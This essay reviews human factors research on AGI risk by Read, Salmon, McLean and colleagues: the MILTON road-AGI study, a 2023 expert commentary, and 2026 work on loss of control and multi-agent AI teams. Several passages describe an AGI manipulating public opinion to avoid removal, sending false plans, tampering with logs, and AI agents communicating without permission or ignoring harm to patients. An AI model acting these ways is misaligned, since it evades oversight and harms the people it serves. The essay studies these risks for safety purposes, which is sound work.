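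The counts are a poor guide to danger. Each link carries several items of information, so an analyst who split crash data into deaths, injuries and near misses would find more safety risks even if the roads were just as safe. The team did not estimate how likely or how severe each risk was, and one of the 21 ways of losing control of MILTON could matter more than all 132 efficiency risks. McLean and colleagues describe harm to learning and improvement as a core finding, but the codes for such harm, whether to MILTON, the roads or both, add up to 362 of the 363 risks. That is too many to help anyone decide what to fix first.

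The public relations risks are more interesting, and the authors say earlier AGI research had not identified them. If MILTON fails to explain its performance, people may come to distrust it and the government may remove it. Removal would be a failure in terms of MILTON's goals, but the public's ability to remove an AGI is also a safeguard against losing control of it, so an AGI that is very good at public relations could be the bigger worry.

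McLean and colleagues come close to making this point. They noticed that phone apps and social media were among the best-connected agents in the network, and suggested that MILTON might use them to turn the public against human drivers. It might also press insurers to raise those drivers' premiums. This is plausible, but it depends on information flowing very well rather than on a broken link.

The method covers only harm that follows when information goes missing. An AGI could have perfect information and still pursue a bad goal, or it could send its controllers a false plan over a link that appears to work. Some of the consequences also depend more on the analysts' beliefs than on the broken link. The paper suggests that if MILTON never receives its objectives, it may pursue its own and leave human control. It might equally do nothing. The Broken Nodes study of the aircraft gave more prominence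 to bad goals, which is a good reason to use several methods on one problem, as the team does.

The study's most useful design idea is that human controllers need to see what the AGI is aware of, including its data, simulations and plans. This idea extends Stanton and Salmon's theory of situation awareness. But it only works if the display is truthful, and the study offers no way to test that.

### Gaps in the MILTON study

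Nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks. McLean and colleagues reply that they include the developers of EAST and have long experience in road safety, and that no experts on AGI road management exist because nobody is building such a system. The last point is true, but traffic engineers could have checked the tasks, and AI researchers could have said whether MILTON's behaviour was plausible. The paper also appeared in *Automation, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2023), a special issue of *Ergonomics* that Read edited with Patrick Waterson. Guest editors often publish in their own issues, and another editor may have handled the paper, but Read's role makes outside checking more desirable.

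The team also left out the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet, such as cyber-attacks, because they were studying whether information arrives rather than how it travels. This is an awkward omission for a system that communicates with the public through apps and social media.

A third gap is the interactions among agents other than MILTON. Read and her co-authors say they left these out, but the network they measured must include some, because the paper reports 546 links and MILTON could have at most 64 with the 32 other agents, counting both directions. The omission therefore seems to apply to the stage of breaking links, where all the published examples between agents involve MILTON. MILTON's connection scores imply 31 direct links. If the team broke only those, they examined about 6% of the social network. They would have missed, for example, a self-driving car and a cyclist misreading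 each other, which is close to the subject of Read's fellowship.

Interactions among machines may matter even more. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that AI agents had communicated with one another without permission. Broken Links removes links that analysts expect, so it has no step for finding a link that nobody planned. Analysts could add such a step by drawing new links between agents and asking what each might carry.

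### Timing and later work

McLean and colleagues call AGI "imminent" in their abstract but set MILTON in 2050, citing estimates published in 2011 and 2016 that AGI would arrive between 2040 and 2070. Forecasts made in late 2026 generally put its arrival earlier. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts define the milestone slightly differently, but even Erdil's is at the early end of the 2040–2070 range.

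An earlier arrival would strengthen the team's case for starting on controls now, but it would also make some details of the envisioned world less plausible. An AGI that took over a state's roads in the early 2030s would have to deal with far more human drivers than MILTON does. The government might also buy a general system from a company instead of commissioning its own, and would then have less say over how the developers built it. The team could rerun the analysis with those assumptions, since the method doesn't depend on the date.

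The project had planned to design and test controls in each of its three families. The MILTON paper suggests some, including better training data and human oversight of the AGI's reasoning, but leaves their development to further research. The aircraft article likewise calls for more work on controls.

The group has since studied future technology in health. Brandon King, the second author of the MILTON paper, completed a thesis in 2024 on the risks of future brain implants that connect to computers, with Salmon as principal supervisor and Read as co-supervisor. In March 2026 Jolene Cox, Brianna Ivory, Salmon and Read published a survey of the Australian public about AI for suicide prevention (abstract on UniSC's profile of Read). Participants judged six imagined systems, some using present-day AI and others AGI. They accepted the AGI systems less readily, and trust was the only predictor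 of whether they would accept them. For present-day AI, expected performance and other people's opinions also predicted acceptance. One possible explanation is that people who can't picture how a system would work have little besides trust on which to base their decision.

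## Read's own views on AGI, and the disagreements around them

Read co-wrote the papers on MILTON and the combat aircraft, so it is hard to tell which opinions in them are hers. Her clearest individual statement dates from 2023, when she and nine other human factors researchers each answered the same three questions: what the main risks of AGI are, which ideas from human factors matter most in developing and running it, and how the discipline can help to make it safe, ethical and usable.

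The ten wrote independently, with an unenforced guideline of 500 words for all three answers. Salmon collated the answers and wrote the introduction and summary, and the group allowed only minor corrections to each person's answers. The answers are a good record of what these ten people thought in the months after ChatGPT appeared, but they are a poor guide to the discipline as a whole because all ten already worked on AI safety, and McLean, Read and Salmon shared an employer.

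Salmon's summary reports a clear consensus that AGI could seriously threaten human health and wellbeing. The separate answers show more disagreement than that.

### Extinction, idleness and overtrust

Read wrote that the most critical risks are existential, and described two nearly opposite ones. In the first, an AGI tries to solve problems such as climate change, armed conflict and food insecurity. It concludes, "probably correctly" in her view, that humans are the problem, and removes them or greatly reduces their numbers. In the second, the AGI protects people and makes life comfortable, and nobody has to work or solve hard problems. Read accepted that this would help the many people in dangerous jobs or poor living conditions, but asked whether people would stop learning, lose their sense of purpose and give up control of their future as a species.

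The first risk depends on the wording of the goal. Killing everyone would stop people damaging the climate, but nobody who wanted to end hunger would accept it as a solution. If an AGI chose it anyway, its goal probably left out the people it was meant to help, as SantaNet's did. Read did not explain how the AGI would gain the power to act on its conclusion, though 500 words left little room for that.

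The second risk is closer to Read's own field, which has long studied what automation does to people's skills and jobs. AI risk researchers have a similar concern. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, including the risk that people who hand decisions to AI lose their agency and become "cognitively enfeebled". On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 5% for every risk, even with practical countermeasures. However, loss of agency was not among the five risks they expected to be most severe, and a five-year forecast is not much of a guide to the superintelligent systems Read had in mind.

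Nancy Cooke, who directs a centre for human, AI and robot teaming at Arizona State University, does not think AGI is possible, because people and machines are intelligent in different ways. She would rather build narrow systems that each do one thing well, as a dog may sniff for drugs or for bombs but not both.

That position is much harder to defend in late 2026. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had the same Claude models write medical software, build a news recommender and draft consulting proposals on subjects from factory waste to hospital costs. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI developers let coding agents work on their own for hours or days. Cooke's argument is mainly against copying the human mind, but AGI as Read's group defines it needs only human-level ability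 across many kinds of task, which a machine could have while thinking very differently from a person. Cooke's other question, why anyone should want AGI, doesn't depend on whether it is possible.

Missy Cummings, a professor of robotics at George Mason University, was more worried about people who think AGI has already arrived or is a few years off. Her example was Tesla drivers who climb into the back seat because the car has driven itself well for a few miles. She expected that somebody who had found ChatGPT helpful with something minor would eventually die after following its medical advice.

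Half of this is now outdated, because given the late-2026 forecasts, expecting AGI within a few years is no longer a sign of confusion. The other half has held up better, since the 272 experts rated health care highly vulnerable to overreliance on AI, although they did not place overreliance among their five most severe risks either.

Read's and Cummings's fears are also more compatible than they seem. Carlucci and colleagues treat overtrust as one way a developer could lose control of its own AI agents. People have good reason to stop checking a system that is usually right, so overtrust may get worse as AI improves.

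### Which ideas would still apply

Read expects many of her discipline's traditional tools to become redundant if superintelligent AGI is everywhere. People probably could not monitor or control such a system through displays designed by human developers. The AGI would design the interfaces itself, and they might look very unfamiliar. Workload, usability and individual situation awareness might still deserve attention, but she thinks ideas about whole systems would matter more.

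One of these is joint optimisation, which would mean changing governments and regulators alongside the technology instead of stretching old arrangements to fit it. Another is distributed cognition, the idea that thinking can be spread across people and machines. Edwin Hutchins, the researcher most associated with it, studied navigation on a ship, where several sailors take bearings, pass them on and plot them on charts, and the ship's position is the product of all these people and tools together. Read suggests that AGI could link people and machines in this way on a far larger scale, perhaps through brain–computer interfaces.

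The experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues allow a small test of this idea on existing machines. In one task, AI agents had to write software that decides whether to treat or discharge intensive care patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. In the test set of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. Even if it treated no one else, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445, so the agents could not fully meet both goals. McLean had raised this worry when answering about risks, saying that an AGI with several goals might drop one to satisfy another.

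In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent split it among eight coder agents, all using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models, the team's software caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With the two least capable models, the gap was about one point and five points. On the news recommender, which had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Nobody could have predicted the team's behaviour from tests of one agent, which supports Read's case for studying the whole system.

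It gives less support to distributed cognition in particular. Averaged over the models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. One explanation is that no agent in the team saw the whole program, since each coder worked on one module. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the complete program and noticed harm to patients, the gap fell to about 17 points. When they also controlled for whether any agent had tried to fix the harm, it fell to about four. So more of the gap was associated with failing to act on the harm than with failing to notice it. Agents in teams tended to ignore a problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent, a pattern psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

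These are statistical associations, and the two steps aren't fully separate because an agent can only fix what it has noticed. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The study covers only Claude models, and it counts a team as less safe when the team leans towards the cost goal, even though meeting that goal was part of the team's instructions. Still, anyone applying distributed cognition to AI should ask who has to act on information as well as where it goes.

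Carlucci and colleagues' work bears on Read's prediction about interfaces. They modelled a company whose AI agent writes code that human staff review. The agent also writes the explanation that comes with the code, so it already shapes what its overseers see, much as Read expected. The reviewer reads that explanation first and may confirm what the agent meant to do without judging the code independently. Reviewers also have to check a growing volume of code in the same amount of time. These are problems of individual attention and workload, concepts that Read thought would fade. She was writing about a much more advanced stage of AI, and Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents without observing any reviewers. But for the systems of 2026, the old concepts look at least as useful as the new ones.

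Read also suggested that the values of sociotechnical theory, such as treating technology as a tool to assist people, could inform value alignment, the effort to give AI systems human values. Chris Baber of the University of Birmingham, a co-author of the 2021 review, argued that alignment cannot solve the risks of AGI. In his view, it rests on the mistaken assumption that human values are clear and consistent enough to turn into numbers for a machine to maximise. The sepsis results don't settle whether he is right, but they do show that a model trained to behave well alone may behave differently in a team, so aligning each system separately would not be enough even if it worked.

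### Whether the discipline can help in time

Read's third and most practical answer is that human factors is uniquely placed to help, because it studies whole systems and has a long record of dealing with the risks of new technology. Its methods can identify what might go wrong, but she wants computer scientists, ethicists, lawyers, regulators and human factors specialists to design AGI together, because the people who will carry out a recommendation should help to write it. She named time and influence as the main obstacles, and said the work had to start before "the genie escapes the bottle".

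Hancock thinks it will probably fail. He wrote that companies adopt human-centred design when it helps them make money and drop it when it seems to threaten returns. He also thinks that professional standards take too long to write, and that an AGI trying to escape its limits might do so in attoseconds. That timescale is rhetoric, since an attosecond is a billionth of a billionth of a second, far less than a computer needs for a single operation.

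His argument about profit is stronger. The 272 experts put competitive dynamics, the pressure on companies and countries to race one another, among the five most severe risks. Slowness is also a problem. In one of Carlucci and colleagues' scenarios, a company's safety staff order an AI agent to shut down after it has done harm, because a warning arrived late or the decision had to go through too many people. But the company could fix that particular delay by letting whoever sees the warning stop the agent at once. Hancock gives good reasons to expect little influence, but they don't show that every safeguard will come too late.

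McLean, who led both the 2021 review and the MILTON study, raised an objection from within the project. He wrote that most human factors methods give a static picture and take a long time to apply, while an AGI would keep learning. He also doubted whether hierarchical methods such as STAMP would suit future systems, which may work more like networks. He wanted the discipline to combine its methods with computer simulation.

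Later users of these methods have run into some of the limits McLean described. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STAMP to classify the ways people could lose control of an AI system. They found it straightforward to apply to an imagined intelligence agency whose AI agent scans chats for bomb threats. But they had not yet fully addressed the cases McLean had in mind, which include systems with several AI agents, systems with no single controller, and AI that improves itself. They call the use of STAMP for AGI an open question.

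Carlucci and colleagues applied two methods from the STAMP family with little change. Their third, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to find harm that builds up from ordinary variation in how people work. Analysts using FRAM normally assume that technology behaves consistently, but Carlucci and colleagues had to drop that assumption for AI agents. They could still use FRAM to describe gradual change, such as staff granting more and more exceptions to a safety rule, so a method without simulation can deal with drift. They would need a company's own records to learn how fast the drift is happening.

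The sepsis experiment gives McLean less support on hierarchy. Group chat, the most network-like arrangement, helped only partly and only with some models. Making every coder personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Teams did best when one agent had authority over the safety of the whole program, including the right to change anyone's code, and the manager wrote a shared safety document. A STAMP analyst would recommend something close to this after finding that nobody was responsible for the whole program's safety. However, the experimenters had built the hierarchy into the teams, and agents that organise themselves may not stay hierarchical.

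### Have AI safety researchers taken up the methods?

Salmon complained in his 2023 answer that people working in AI safety did not fully understand what his discipline does. Catherine Burns of the University of Waterloo, another of the ten, thought human factors researchers were already behind and should publish where computer scientists would read their work.

AI safety researchers have since taken up systems methods, but mainly from Leveson. The 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World* takes its title from her book and recommends the book as a way to think about losing control of AI. Its author had used one of Leveson's diagrams as a starting point for risk modelling at the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2024. The essay adds that AI poses a difficulty road safety does not, because a capable AI could act on any of the levels meant to control it, for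 example by lobbying lawmakers or tampering with the logs its operators rely on.

Neither the essay nor the papers by Carlucci, Barrett and their colleagues cite Read, Salmon or McLean. Few people seem to have adopted the methods, too. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both papers, which came out of programmes that bring people into AI safety and governance research. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that AI developers use the methods internally, but they worked from outside, using published material. This work does not meet Read's condition that the people who must act on the findings help to produce them.

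The 2021 review has been taken up more widely than the methods. The March 2026 version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 documents, including the review. Slattery and colleagues also used the review as one of four key papers to check whether their search was finding the right material. By November 2025 it had 199 citations, making it the tenth most cited of the documents they ranked.

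That influence is real, but it comes from a list of risks rather than a systems analysis. The list also lacks detail in places. When Slattery and colleagues sorted risks by whether somebody intended the harm, they classed none of the review's risks as clearly intended or clearly unintended. Only 7% of the frameworks they collected covered risks from interactions between multiple AI systems, so the gap that McLean and Barrett noticed extends well beyond human factors.

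### Read's later work on AI

Several of the ten had recommended research on teamwork as a guide to working with AGI. In 2026 Read, Salmon, McLean, Cooke and five others reviewed how researchers had used the "Big Five", a widely cited model of what makes teams effective. According to the abstract on UniSC's profile of Read, none of the 38 articles they found applied the model to teams of people and autonomous machines. Just under a third assessed all the model's parts, and few examined whether those parts were related to team performance.

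McLean questioned in 2023 whether existing teamwork theory suited such teams, and the review shows that users of this model had not tried to find out. It would be a natural place to start because it includes monitoring teammates' work and stepping in to help, which the AI coders often failed to do.

In a survey for *Investigating acceptance of current and future artificial intelligence systems for suicide prevention*, Cox, Ivory and colleagues (2026) asked Australians to rate how well they expected each imagined system to work, how easy it would be to use, what other people would think, whether they would have the support to use it, and whether they trusted it. Participants also described risks and benefits in their own words, including harm to mental health care, threats to humanity, and the possibility that AI might encourage people to seek help.

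Ease of use did not predict acceptance of either the AGI systems or the present-day ones. This seems to fit Read's view that usability will matter less, but the result isn't specific to AGI. Trust was the only factor that predicted acceptance of the AGI systems, but it is close in meaning to acceptance, and someone who would accept a system is likely to report trusting it. The survey is better evidence of how people first react to a description than of what a person in crisis would do.

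Read's largest current commitment in AI concerns present-day systems. She is the first of ten investigators, including Salmon, on the Centre of Research Excellence in Human Factors and AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council has funded the centre from 1 November 2025. Decision support software helps clinicians choose what to do, such as by flagging a patient who may have sepsis.

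This is closer to Cummings's concern than to the existential risks Read put first in 2023. It also removes the main weakness of the MILTON study, because researchers can watch clinicians use the software and compare the failures they predicted with those that occur. The centre could study, for example, whether doctors and nurses still check a patient themselves when the software raises no alarm, and who is responsible for a case it misses.
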